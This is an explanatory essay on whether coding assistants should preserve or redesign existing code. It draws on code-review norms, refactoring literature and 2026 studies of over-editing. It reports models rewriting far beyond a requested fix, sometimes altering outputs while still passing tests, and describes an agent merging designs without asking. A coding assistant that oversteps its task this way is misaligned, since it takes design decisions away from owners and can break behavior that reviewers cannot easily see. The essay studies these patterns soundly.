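# When coding assistants should keep a user's existing design and when they should propose a better one

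## What choice does a coding assistant face when code already has a design?

A coding assistant is an AI system that writes or edits code for a user. Some assistants complete the line a programmer is typing. Others, called coding agents, read files, run commands and edit a project over many steps. Both usually work with code that somebody has already written. Fowler (2019), in *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?*, points out that almost all programming, even on a new system, happens inside an existing code base. That code has a design, and the assistant must follow it, suggest a better one, or make a better one.

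### Designs, patches, tests and rewards

A design is how programmers have divided code into parts, how those parts depend on each other, and which conventions they share. At the scale of a whole system, textbooks call it architecture. In a 2003 definition included in the CMU Software Engineering Institute's *Published Software Architecture Definitions*, Bass, Clements and Kazman define architecture as a system's elements, the properties other elements can rely on, and the relationships among them. By this definition, every program has an architecture, good or bad, even if nobody knows what it is. Any existing code an assistant works on therefore has a design, though often nobody has written it down.

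People who only use a program cannot see its internal design. Fowler imagines two flight-delay apps that work equally well, one with tidy code priced at $10 and the other with messy code priced at $6. The tidy app is worth the extra $4 only because programs change, and a programmer adding a feature to messy code spends longer working out where it goes and makes more mistakes. Fowler concedes that nobody can measure a team's output well, and he bases his claim that poor code slows developers within weeks on what skilled developers he knows have told him. He later added a study by Adam Tornhill and Markus Borg of 39 commercial code bases, in which fixing an issue took more than twice as long in low-quality code. They graded the code with their own tool, and the harder parts of a program may be both messier and slower to fix, so the figure only suggests how much bad design slows developers.

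A coding agent edits a project in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's agent Codex. A program sends the user's request to the language model, which returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list a folder or run a command. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the model's input and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which may be a report of finished work or a question for the user.

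A patch is the set of line changes that turns the old code into the new code. Programmers check a patch with tests, small programs that give the code chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A test might check that a $20 book costs $18 after a 10% discount. On shared projects, the author then opens a pull request, which proposes the change so that collaborators can discuss it before it joins the main code, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*. A maintainer, a developer responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it. Reviewers have customs about what belongs in a pull request.

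Refactoring, as Fowler (2004) defines it in *Definition Of Refactoring*, is a change to a program's internal structure that makes it easier to understand and modify while its observable behavior stays the same. Unchanged behavior is hard to confirm, because tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, cite work showing that refactorings by language models can pass the existing tests and still change what the code does.

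The models behind these assistants learn some of their habits through reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts a task many times, and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from tests, human ratings or another model. If only the tests count, a one-line fix and a rewrite of the whole file get the same reward as long as both pass. A different reward can teach a different habit. For example, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to make smaller repairs.

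### A student discount, and three places that compute prices

Suppose a shop's software computes prices in three separate places: the website's checkout, the screen where staff enter phone orders, and the program that prints invoices. Each adds up the items, applies any sale and adds tax. The owner asks a coding assistant to add a student discount at the checkout. The assistant could respond in four ways:

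- (a) edit the checkout and leave it at that;
- (b) edit the checkout and mention that two other places also compute prices;
- (c) ask first whether to merge the three calculations into one;
- (d) merge them without asking, with the discount built in.

Merging without being asked is overreach, which means changing a design when the user did not ask for the change and the task did not need it. The task here did not need the merge because the discount works without it. The merge is also a tangled refactoring, because it comes in a patch whose stated purpose is the discount, and the reviewer has to work out which lines serve which purpose.

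Making the edit without comment may be the right choice, or it may be silent deference, which means following a seriously flawed design without mentioning the flaw. That depends on whether the three separate calculations are a flaw in this shop, which the assistant can't determine from the code alone.

The checkout might compute 8% tax on the whole order, while the invoice program computes it item by item. On three notebooks at $1.05 each, the first method gives 25.2 cents, which rounds to 25. The second gives 8.4 cents per notebook, which rounds to 8, or 24 cents in all. An assistant that merges the calculations has to pick one method. The one-cent difference could be a bug, as it appears to be from the code alone, or the shop's accountant could have asked for it. If no test includes an order where the two methods differ, the merged version can pass every test and still change the invoices.

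*DRY is about Knowledge* (Verraes, 2014) describes a very similar case. DRY stands for "don't repeat yourself", a common rule against duplicated code. In Verraes's example, identical code limits both a basket and a shipment to three products. The shipment limit might exist because the product is a flammable chemical. If the business later accepts bigger baskets and splits them across several shipments, a programmer who raises the limit in merged code also raises it for shipments. Verraes treats these as two rules that happen to look alike, and he would check with the business before merging them. *Don't DRY Your Code Prematurely* (Maksimovich, 2024), advice that Google circulated to its engineers, makes the same point with deadlines for tasks and for payments, and recommends keeping behaviors separate when in doubt.

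A bad merge can also do damage slowly. In *The Wrong Abstraction*, Metz describes a programmer who extracts duplicated code into one shared piece. When a new requirement almost fits, the next programmer feels bound to keep the shared piece, so they add a setting and a condition to handle the difference. Others do the same until nobody can follow the code. In the shop, the result would be a single price function with switches for phone orders, invoices, students and each later exception. Metz concludes that duplication does far less harm than the wrong shared code.

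These are all reasons not to merge the copies unasked. But if the shop has a single pricing rule that programmers happened to write out three times, quietly adding the discount only to the checkout also does harm. A student pays $18 at the checkout and receives an invoice for $20. thoughtbot's programming guide *Ruby Science* warns that duplicate versions of a rule drift apart and become harder to merge, and that a bug fixed in one copy can remain in another. The discount adds another difference, and anyone who later considers merging the copies will have to guess whether it was intentional.

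Metz's story also counts against deferring to existing code. Her later programmers go wrong because they preserve what they find. She observes that people take the mere presence of code as a sign that it is correct and necessary, especially when it is confusing. Following her advice to prefer duplication can therefore mean changing an existing design, since her remedy is to undo the shared code and start again from the duplicates.

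These writers argue from experience and small invented examples, without measurements. They disagree less than their slogans suggest, because the rule against repetition was about knowledge from the start. Two pieces of code should change together if they express the same rule, and otherwise be free to change separately. The shop's case also depends on whether the code expresses one rule or two, and the owner may be the only person who knows.

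An assistant has little basis for guessing an unstated reason behind a design. Hodgson (2025), in *Why Your AI Coding Assistant Keeps Doing It Wrong*, compares a coding agent to a new hire who is always on their first day and has read the onboarding material but doesn't know the team's unwritten conventions. Garg (2026), in *Patterns for Reducing Friction in AI-Assisted Development*, adds that an assistant without project context falls back on the patterns most common in its training data, whether or not they suit the project. The new-hire comparison is now slightly out of date, because Anthropic's coding agent saves notes on a user's preferences and loads them in later sessions, according to the company's *How Claude Code works*. Those notes help with facts that came up in an earlier conversation, but they can't supply an accountant's reason that nobody typed in.

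### Size, necessity and quality are separate questions

People often call a patch excessive because it is long. To measure excess length, Zhu and colleagues planted small bugs in working code, so they knew the smallest correct repair, and subtracted the normalized size of that repair from the normalized size of the model's. The difference, called the excess edit distance, suits local repairs. They explicitly exclude architectural refactoring, because a broad rewrite is intended there. In the shop's case, the measure would count the merge as excess even if the owner had asked for it.

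Goel and colleagues test whether a patch needed all its parts by undoing one block of changed lines at a time and rerunning the tests. In their example, a function that reads dates crashes on empty input, and an imagined agent submits four blocks: a check on the input's type, the actual fix, a renamed variable and a leftover debugging message. Only undoing the fix makes a test fail, so one block in four was necessary and the patch has a necessity precision of 1/4. The other three blocks are over-editing, which means changing more code than the task requires. They are hardly overreach, since they leave the program's design much the same.

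The same procedure can be applied to the shop. Suppose the merge, which the user didn't ask for, consists of four blocks. One is a new file with the shared price function, and the other three edit the checkout, the phone screen and the invoice program to use it. Suppose also that the tests cover the discount and some ordinary prices.

| Block undone | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shared price function | All three places break | Needed |
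| Checkout edit | The discount disappears | Needed |
| Phone-order edit | The old calculation returns and tests pass | Not needed |
| Invoice edit | The old calculation returns and tests pass | Not needed |

The merge scores 2/4, while an edit to the checkout alone scores 1/1. The method checks only whether a block can be removed from this particular patch, not whether a smaller patch would have worked, so it counts the shared function as needed even though the discount never required it. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that several blocks may be removable together when none is removable alone.

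If the shop has a single pricing rule, the two blocks that failed the check are also what make the merge worthwhile. Next year's price change will take one edit instead of three, a benefit that today's tests cannot measure. Goel and colleagues treat the unneeded share as an upper limit on real excess because somebody may still want code that no test requires. The checkout-only edit is as small as it could be and entirely necessary, but it may leave the shop with a worse design than before. To judge that, someone has to know which changes are coming and which differences are deliberate.

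### What the assistant can see, and who is watching

An assistant that completes single lines hardly faces the choice. Anthropic contrasts its agent, which can search a whole project, with inline assistants that see only the current file. An assistant limited to the checkout file cannot see the phone screen or the invoice program, so it can neither merge their calculations nor point them out. The programmer stays responsible for the design. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, puts this kind of help at the lowest of six levels, where a person decides on every suggestion.

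A supervised agent can choose any of the four responses. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a user asks for a like button, and the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back the result for the user to check. The user is close by, so a question about the three price calculations takes perhaps a minute. Agents do ask such questions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes half a million completed turns in Claude Code. When the agent stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that these may not have been the right moments to stop, and the figure does not show how often the agent should have asked but didn't.

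Users who supervise an agent can still miss changes to the design. When an agent requests permission to edit the invoice file, it doesn't ask whether the shop should have one pricing rule, and a busy user may just click yes. Osmani calls this approval fatigue. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, newer users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still watching. Claude Code has since changed its starting mode to one in which an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones. The classifier may not flag an ordinary edit to a price calculation, even when the edit alters the design. Planning mode comes closer to asking first, because the agent proposes changes without editing the source files.

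Some coding agents run unattended. GitHub's *About coding agent* describes one that takes an assigned task, works in the background and returns a pull request. If the agent stops to ask about the duplicated prices, the discount may be delayed until morning, but if it merges them without asking, the reviewer first sees the new design after it is built. Leaving a note in the pull request takes little time by comparison, though the owner sees it only after the edit and it helps only if somebody reads it.

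Osmani would set an agent's freedom by how quickly people will notice a mistake and how cleanly they can undo it. The shop can easily restore its files, but it can't easily undo invoices already sent with the wrong tax. He also recommends writing down the scope, the non-goals and when the agent should consult a person before a run begins. For the discount, the owner could tell the agent to leave phone orders and invoices alone, or to report any other place that computes prices. But the owner can only do that if they already know those places exist.

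## What do code-review norms say about changing an existing design?

Programmers faced the choice in the shop example long before AI, and some organizations have written rules for how colleagues should handle it. Google's rules are a useful starting point because they are public and detailed, and other projects have copied them. For example, *The purpose of code review*, a guide for the tidyverse family of packages in the statistics language R, repeats Google's central rule almost word for word.

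### Google's rules for reviewers and authors

At Google, another engineer must approve almost every patch before it joins the shared code. Google's guide for reviewers warns that approving poor patches lets the code decay in small steps, while making every patch a struggle discourages people from improving anything. As a compromise, its main rule is that reviewers should approve a patch once it definitely improves the overall health of the code, even if it isn't perfect. They can still turn down a feature they don't want, and outside an emergency they should not accept a patch that makes the code worse. They mark optional suggestions "Nit:" to distinguish them from required changes.

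Under this rule, reviewers compare a patch with the existing code, not with the best design anyone can think of. In the shop's code, a reviewer could suggest merging the three price calculations, but couldn't fairly delay a sound discount patch just because the calculations were already scattered.

Google treats design as a matter of principle rather than taste, so an author's preference decides only when the author can show, with data or sound engineering arguments, that several approaches are equally good. Google adds in a book chapter on its review process that reviewers should propose an alternative only if it is easier to understand or works better. They should also ask why the author did something before assuming it is wrong. MIT Open Learning's *Code Review* goes a little further and asks reviewers to assume that the author already considered the alternatives. A reviewer with a complex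 alternative should talk to the author first and then perhaps open a separate pull request, without changing the author's branch.

Google treats consistency with existing code as a tie-breaker. A reviewer can ask for it only if no other rule settles the matter and matching the old code doesn't make the system worse. A written style guide takes precedence over the surrounding code. Google's checklist for reviewers, which the company Advinans has republished as *What to look for in a code review*, also tells them to encourage the author to file a bug and leave a note in the code so that somebody cleans up the old part later. Existing code therefore doesn't justify copying a harmful pattern without flagging it.

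Under the same checklist, reviewers should look for over-engineering, which means making code more general than it needs to be or adding functions that nobody needs yet. Developers should solve the problem they have now and leave future problems until they can see what those problems actually are. A single price function that allows for discounts the shop has never offered would be over-engineered, even if the owner had asked for the merge.

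Google's *Small CLs* says refactoring should usually go in its own patch (a CL, or changelist, is Google's term for a patch under review). For example, moving or renaming a class belongs in one patch and fixing a bug in that class in another, because reviewers understand each more easily alone. Small cleanups, such as a better name for a local variable, can be included with other changes. About 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a patch and 1,000 usually too large, and a reviewer may reject a patch for its size alone. The Google chapter is stricter about bug fixes and tells authors to resist fixing anything else. Extra changes lengthen the review and make it harder to test for new faults or to undo the patch if it causes trouble.

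Separating the changes also makes mistakes in the shop's code easier to catch. If a pull request only merges the three calculations, every price should stay the same. A reviewer can run last month's orders through the old and new code, and any invoice that differs, even by a cent, shows that the merge changed something. If the same pull request also adds the student discount, some totals are supposed to change, so an unintended one-cent difference is much easier to miss. *Small CLs* also suggests doing the refactoring first when it makes the feature simpler to add.

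### Improving code in passing

Many programmers, including the software consultant Robert C. Martin, think these habits leave too much mess in place. In *The Boy Scout Rule*, Martin adapts the Scouts' rule about leaving a campground cleaner than you found it. He says programmers should leave any code they work on a little cleaner than they found it, no matter who wrote it, and should tidy at least one thing besides their own addition. He expects that if everyone did this, software would steadily improve instead of decaying, but he offers this as a thought experiment and has no data for it.

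Fowler (2011), in *Opportunistic Refactoring*, gives a better argument for the same habit. Programmers who improve whatever they happen to be working on will improve the most visited code most often, which is where clean code helps, and they don't have to predict which parts will need changes next year. He wants unclear code fixed immediately or within a few minutes, even in a distant part of the program. If that would break the programmer's concentration, he wants them to make a note and come back the same day, because cleanups left for another day often never happen.

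Fowler warns that one fix reveals another, and a programmer can spend the afternoon on them, so somebody has to judge when to stop. He refactors only when the tests pass, and is wary of areas with few tests. Cleanups also make it harder to merge work that colleagues have done separately for more than a couple of days. He believes most teams refactor too little, but describes this as a "sense".

In *When the Boy Scout Rule Fails*, philou points out that the habit keeps individual files readable, while the overall structure improves slowly or not at all. In the shop, a programmer following Martin's rule might tidy the checkout's code every month for years and still leave three separate price calculations in place.

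The programmer Kent Beck treats changing an existing design as a question of timing. He calls small structural improvements "tidyings", and a programmer can make them before a change in behavior, after it, later or never. Beck (2022), in *Software Design*, says the best reason never to tidy code is that nobody will ever change its behavior again. In the other cases, he asks whether tidying will lower or postpone costs, bring in revenue sooner, or reduce the number of places the programmer has to edit. According to the reader's notes by Lebrero (2024), in *Book notes*, tidying after a change makes sense if the programmer will soon change the same area again, and tidying later means keeping a list.

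Beck (2023) argues in *Tidy First?* that programmers can tidy code freely because tidying is easy to undo. A programmer who moves some lines into a helper function and dislikes the result can move them back. Beck contrasts this with sending out 100,000 tax notices with the wrong number on them. In *Structure & Behavior PRs*, he therefore proposes that each pull request change either structure or behavior, but not both, and he expects reviewers to approve the structural ones quickly. He presents this as an experiment for teams to try for a week and reports no results.

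The label can mislead reviewers. The shop's merge looks structural, so a reviewer might approve it quickly and miss the change in rounding. Even a faultless refactoring can become hard to reverse. Google has seen developers start to rely on new code very soon after it is added, so undoing it breaks their work too.

### Leaving alone what nobody understands

The best-known argument for restraint comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. In *The Thing* (1929), he imagines a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer refuses to let him until he can explain what the fence is for. Programmers call this principle Chesterton's fence, and the invoice program's item-by-item tax is a good example of such a fence.

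Chesterton's principle allows people to remove a fence once they know why it was put up, and they may well find that the reason no longer applies. The principle works badly when nobody can find the reason or there never was one. Followed strictly, it would then keep every accidental design choice in the code forever, which is the mistake Metz warns about. It also ignores the harm that keeping the fence can do. A sensible reading is that people should search harder for a reason when a wrong removal could do more harm.

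Some review norms are meant partly to record why code was written or changed. Google's checklist calls for comments that explain why code exists, since the code can show only what it does. Chromium, the browser project, asks authors to describe each patch so that an engineer five years later could understand why the change was made.

Joel Spolsky, who ran a software company, applied a similar argument to whole programs in *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (Joel on Software, 2000). His main example is Netscape, which rewrote its browser from scratch and released nothing major for almost three years while its market share collapsed. He argues that programmers want to rewrite because code is harder to read than to write, so other people's code looks like a mess. He describes a two-page function that only displays a window. Its odd-looking lines fix bugs that occur when a computer lacks Internet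 Explorer, when memory is low, or when a user pulls out the floppy disk halfway through. Each bug took weeks of real use to find, and a rewrite discards the fixes.

His evidence is a handful of companies he picked because their rewrites went badly, and he doesn't count rewrites that went well. The argument is also weaker where programmers added a test with each bug fix, as Google asks them to. If a test simulates the missing floppy disk, a rewrite that doesn't handle it will fail that test.

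Spolsky's advice is also much less conservative than his title suggests. He describes spending several months restructuring one product without discarding working code, and he is happy to rewrite a slow component or rename badly named things. Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, mostly agrees and cites the Linux kernel, where developers tend to turn old code into new code step by step. Neither would object to carefully merging three price calculations, but both would want to know about the accountant first.

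### What studies of human patches found

Keeping patches small seems likely to reduce bugs, and a natural place to look for support is *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (Nagappan and Ball, 2005). Nagappan and Ball studied the changes between Windows Server 2003 and its first service pack, across 2,465 compiled program files built from about 45 million lines of code. For each file, they compared the amount of change, or churn, with the number of defects per thousand lines.

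Raw totals, such as the number of lines added or changed, accounted for about 5% of the variation in defect density. Eight relative measures, such as the share of a file's code that had changed, together accounted for 81%. The share of changed code had a correlation of 0.88 with defect density, where 1 means the two rank the files identically.

This is good evidence that heavily changed parts of a program have more defects, but it is little evidence about the size of a patch. The measure closest to patch size, the average number of lines per change, had a correlation of only 0.26. The study also can't show whether churn causes defects or defects cause churn, because fixing bugs adds churn. Dividing both churn and defects by the number of lines of code can also inflate the correlation, although the share of source files changed, which doesn't use the line count, had nearly as high a correlation.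 All the data come from one very large system.

Some of the evidence on the rule against mixing purposes is about how often people break it. In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, Herzig and Zeller (2013) examined more than 7,000 commits (recorded sets of changes) from five open-source Java projects. They found that 7% to 20% of bug fixes, depending on the project, were "tangled", meaning that they also did something else. Those figures are lower limits, because Herzig and Zeller left a commit unclassified whenever they were in doubt. By a later count of their data, they judged 298 bug fixes tangled and 251 not, and could not decide on 2,498.

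Herzig and Zeller measured how tangled commits, which mix unrelated changes, harm research. Researchers who assume that every file in a bug-fixing commit had a bug will wrongly blame at least 16.6% of source files on average. But Herzig and Zeller think it is natural for programmers to tangle changes and that nobody should forbid it. If a misleading function name caused a bug, they count renaming the function as part of the fix.

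For *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) had four people independently label each changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. A label was accepted if at least three of them agreed. Between 17% and 32% of all changes corrected the bug. Most of the rest were changes such as tests and documentation, which a reviewer would usually welcome. In the code that users run, though, 66% to 87% of the changes were part of the fix.

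The labelers, software researchers who had time to study each commit, failed to agree on 14.3% of the lines in that code, mostly over whether a change was part of the fix. People or coding assistants told to change only what a task requires can therefore reasonably disagree about a fair number of changes.

Dallmeier, whose work Herzig and Zeller cite, earlier measured something similar to Goel and colleagues' necessity precision in patches written by people. He reduced bug fixes from two open-source projects to the changes that were enough to make the tests pass. On average, only half of the changed statements were responsible for the fix, so people evidently don't write minimal patches either. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Dallmeier counted statements and Goel and colleagues count blocks.

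Separating changes helps reviewers somewhat. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) describes a controlled experiment in which 28 developers, both professionals and graduate students, reviewed code changes either together or split by purpose. Those with split changes raised fewer false alarms, but they didn't find more real defects or better understand the reasons for the change. With 28 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on defects. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) reports that smaller changes seem to get a first response sooner.

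*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) is the fullest description of review at Google. It draws on logs of about 9 million reviewed changes from 2014 to 2016, interviews with 12 employees and a survey sent to 98 others, of whom 44 replied. Google's developers follow the norm of small patches. The median change was 24 lines long and passed review in under four hours, usually with one reviewer. An early employee told the researchers that Google introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. The developers valued the process, but the study covers one company, where most of its authors worked, and has no comparison group working under different rules.

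The main argument for small, single-purpose patches is therefore that they help reviewers. The studies don't show that such patches contain fewer bugs.

### When the author is a coding assistant

Google wrote its code-review guide for people reviewing other people's work. The public version has been read-only since November 2025, according to the blog gu-log (2026), so Google is unlikely to adapt it to coding agents.

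Google tells reviewers to defer to a patch's author on the approach taken in the patch, so that they don't block good work over matters of taste. The author gets no special rights over the rest of the code. An engineer at Google can propose a change to any part of the code base, but an owner of that part has to approve it. So an assistant that writes a patch to add a student discount isn't entitled to choose the shop's design.

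An assistant working with an existing design is closer to a reviewer looking at somebody else's work, so the norms for reviewers fit it quite well. The assistant should ask why the code is the way it is before treating it as wrong, and it should object only if the design is deficient, not merely different from what it would have written. It should propose a complex alternative separately. These norms also discourage silent deference. Google wants reviewers to feel free to mention anything that could be better, as long as they mark minor points as optional, and an assistant can do the same in its closing message or in the pull request.

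Code review is a poor comparison when a coding assistant has a question about the existing design. A Google reviewer can usually ask the author and hear back soon, but whoever wrote a shop's invoice program may have left years ago, and the present owner may never have read the code.

AI also makes these norms easier to follow. *Small CLs* says that splitting a patch after writing it can be a lot of work. According to Lebrero's notes, Beck advises throwing a tangled patch away and starting again with the tidying, which most people would hate to do. A coding agent can redo the work in minutes, so effort is a much weaker excuse for leaving a refactoring tangled with other changes when an assistant wrote it.

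Reviewers still have to read the cleanups an assistant writes. Suppose a small cleanup takes a programmer ten minutes to write and a colleague five minutes to check. The ten minutes limit how many cleanups the programmer makes. If an assistant writes them in seconds and adds twelve a day, the colleague spends an hour a day checking changes that nobody requested. Martin's rule of tidying at least one other thing is reasonable for a programmer who spends time on each cleanup, but much less reasonable for an assistant whose cleanups take up only the reviewer's time.

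Fowler distrusts postponed cleanups because busy people don't come back to them. His case for acting immediately is also weaker if the owner can hand the cleanup to an agent tomorrow as a separate task, since writing it down today then loses little. But someone has to read the notes, and an assistant that leaves a dozen after every small edit will soon teach people to skip them.

Spolsky's argument against rewrites still partly applies to coding agents. He worried about the years and money a rewrite takes, and a fast agent reduces both, but it doesn't recover the fixes that exist only as strange-looking lines in the old code. His observation that code is harder to read than to write matters more than before, because the people responsible for the program now have to read a rewrite that none of them wrote.

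Google's handling of patches written by tools is a precedent for coding assistants. Engineers there have long run tools that make the same kind of change across the whole code base, and people still review the results. According to the Google chapter, reviewers should comment only on problems specific to their own code and not request extra improvements, because the engineer running the tool may have hundreds of patches in progress.

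Changes by coding agents don't warrant the same leniency. Google's reviewers can skip asking whether the overall change is a good idea because others have already reviewed the process that generates it. When an agent decides to merge three price calculations, it makes a new design decision that nobody has examined. Google's practice would be a much better precedent if the owner had already approved the merge and the agent were only carrying it out in forty files.

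An agent that can run commands can partly meet Chesterton's demand by searching the project's comments, tests and history for the reason behind the item-by-item tax. If an earlier programmer described the patch as carefully as Chromium asks, the agent may find the reason within a minute. If it finds nothing, a reason may still exist, so it has to ask the owner. If the owner replies in the chat that the accountant wanted it that way, the agent should record that in a comment or the pull request, where the next programmer will find it.

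## How much do assistants change beyond what was asked?

One unrequested cleanup takes a reviewer a few minutes, so the total time reviewers spend depends on how many assistants make. Three teams measured this in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Zhu and colleagues found that models fixing a tiny bug often rewrite much of the function around it. Goel and colleagues found that agents working on real projects write about as little unnecessary code as human developers do. In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues found that agents refactor less often than humans do while fixing something else. The teams counted different things and compared them with different standards, which explains most of the conflict.

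### Planted bugs with a known smallest fix

Zhu and colleagues started from 400 Python functions that came with correct solutions and tests. They planted one or two bugs in each, for example by turning "less than" into "less than or equal to", and kept a function only if the bug made its tests fail. The functions average about ten lines. In half of them, the smallest fix changes a single token (one word, number or symbol). The smallest fix never touches more than two lines.

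A model then received the buggy function with a description of what it should do, and returned a repaired version. To score the repair, they compare three versions of the function: the buggy code C, the correct original G and the model's version M. The distance d(X, Y) is the number of tokens that must change to turn one version into the other, counting insertions, deletions and replacements, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. Comments and spacing don't count. The score is then:

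excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose the buggy function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong. The smallest fix has a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. If a model fixes that token and adds 50 tokens of input checks, it has made 51 changes and the function now has 150 tokens. Its distance is 51/150, or 0.34, and its excess is 0.33. If it instead fixes the token and replaces 19 others, its distance is 20/100, or 0.20, and its excess is 0.19.

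A score of 0 means the repair is as small as the known fix. Scores stay below 1 and rise slowly for very long additions, because the denominator is the length of the longer version. Adding 300 tokens to the same function gives an excess of 0.74, only a little over twice the score for adding 50.

Zhu and colleagues gave one of the functions to 20 models, five times each. A boundary in it is off by one, and changing a single line is enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which validate the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Its version passes the same five tests. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the bug didn't require a long fix.

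The table shows how some of the models did across all 400 functions, with reasoning turned on and no instruction to preserve the code.

| Model | Functions repaired | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 0.07 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86% | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 0.14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 0.30 |
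| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 0.44 |

The average excess over all 50 model settings was 0.195, close to that of the example with 19 needless replacements. Zhu and colleagues emphasize that a model can repair many functions and still rewrite a lot. Their main example is GPT-5.5, which had about four times the excess of Claude Opus 4.7. Their full results also show, with less discussion, that the models that repaired the most functions tended to change the least. Perhaps this is because each rewritten line is another chance to break something, which would also explain why an instruction to preserve existing code slightly raised the models' success rate.

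Reasoning reduced the excess for some models and increased it for others. Larger models did not reliably make smaller edits. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the 32-billion-parameter model's successful repairs had a higher excess (0.127) than the 14-billion-parameter model's (0.108).

Models also rewrote a lot of the code around bugs that were easy for them to fix. They repaired 87% of bugs in slices, which select part of a list, but these repairs had the highest excess of any bug type, at 0.35. Zhu and colleagues think a wrong boundary can look like a sign of wider carelessness, so the model starts to treat correct code as suspect.

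### What the extra code does

Zhu and colleagues collected 10,000 repairs by five models to find out what models add. Of these, 8,195 passed the tests. They examined the 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5 and categorized them, sometimes placing a repair in several categories.

| Kind of extra edit | Share of the 530 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broad checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | A fix to one condition also adds JSON parsing and handling for several other input types |
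| Rewriting the calculation | 63.2% | New dictionaries and loops replace a simple count of fruit |
| Changing outputs or side effects | 34.7% | The function writes one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Adding features | 23.6% | A plot gains a legend, a grid and extra lines |
| Adding backup data or resources | 3.2% | The function gains a built-in word list |

Changes to outputs are the most worrying of these. A richer plot is mostly a nuisance, but if another program reads the file one record at a time, the JSON array will break that program, even though the repaired function passes all its tests.

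These 530 repairs are extreme cases, about 6% of those that passed. Roughly a third of the passing repairs had no excess, and half had an excess of 0.1 or less. GPT-5.5 assigned the categories and also wrote 213 of the 530 repairs. Without those 213, the share with broad checks and fallbacks falls to 53%. When five models independently labeled a sample, they agreed well on most categories but only moderately on whether a repair had changed the function's outputs.

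The excess score matches human judgment well. Three developers, each with five to ten years of experience, compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority had a preference, it favored the repair with less excess 95% of the time on ease of review and 97% of the time on faithfulness to the original. The developers were acquaintances of the researchers, and comparing pairs doesn't show how much excess a reviewer would tolerate.

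A reasonable repair can also score high. One person read 100 high-scoring repairs and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and 4 were unclear.

The experiment may also have encouraged rewriting. The request ended with "Fix and complete my function", and "complete" could reasonably mean adding things. The model had to return the whole function, so rewriting a line took no more effort than copying it. It had no project to look at and couldn't run any tests. These averages therefore may not apply to agents that edit files in place.

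Another team found the same basic pattern in a different set of programs. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Zhu, Chai and colleagues also planted bugs in working programs and saw leading models regenerate correct but over-edited solutions where a targeted fix was enough.

### Removing a patch one block at a time

Nobody knows the smallest possible fix in a real project, so studies compare agents' patches with those the project's own developers wrote. The agents' patches are much bigger. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. The median system's successful patches contained 122% more changes than the developers' patches. Goel and colleagues tested newer models on the same problems, and the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did.

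The extra lines might be useful, so that doesn't show that agents over-edit. To check, Goel and colleagues undid parts of each patch and reran the tests, as in the date-reading example. They ran 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, and kept the 6,728 patches that passed their task's tests. They divided each patch into blocks, where a block is a run of neighboring changed lines in one file or a whole new file. A block counted as needed if undoing it made the tests fail or left code that no longer parsed. Necessity precision here is the share of code blocks that were needed, excluding blocks that contain only tests, documentation, settings, comments or formatting. They graded the developers' patches the same way.

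An agent's test edits have to be excluded because the benchmark overwrites the project's test files with its own before grading. Undoing those edits could never make anything fail, so they would all look unnecessary.

On SWE-bench Verified, of the blocks that agents changed without the grading tests requiring it, only 21% were code. Another 61% were tests, 13% were documentation, and 5% were comments or formatting. Outside test files, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developers did, but only 0.86 times as many lines of code. The human bug fixes that Herbold and colleagues labeled have a similar makeup.

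The agents' tests do catch bugs. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, the existing tests in the same files caught 46%, and the benchmark's own tests caught 77%. The agents' tests also caught about a fifth of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. But someone has to read the added tests. The usual way to confirm that a test detects the original bug is to see it fail before the fix and pass afterward, and the agents saw this in only 9% of the patches with tests.

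The agents' code had an average necessity precision of 0.887, compared with 0.864 for the developers' code. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more.

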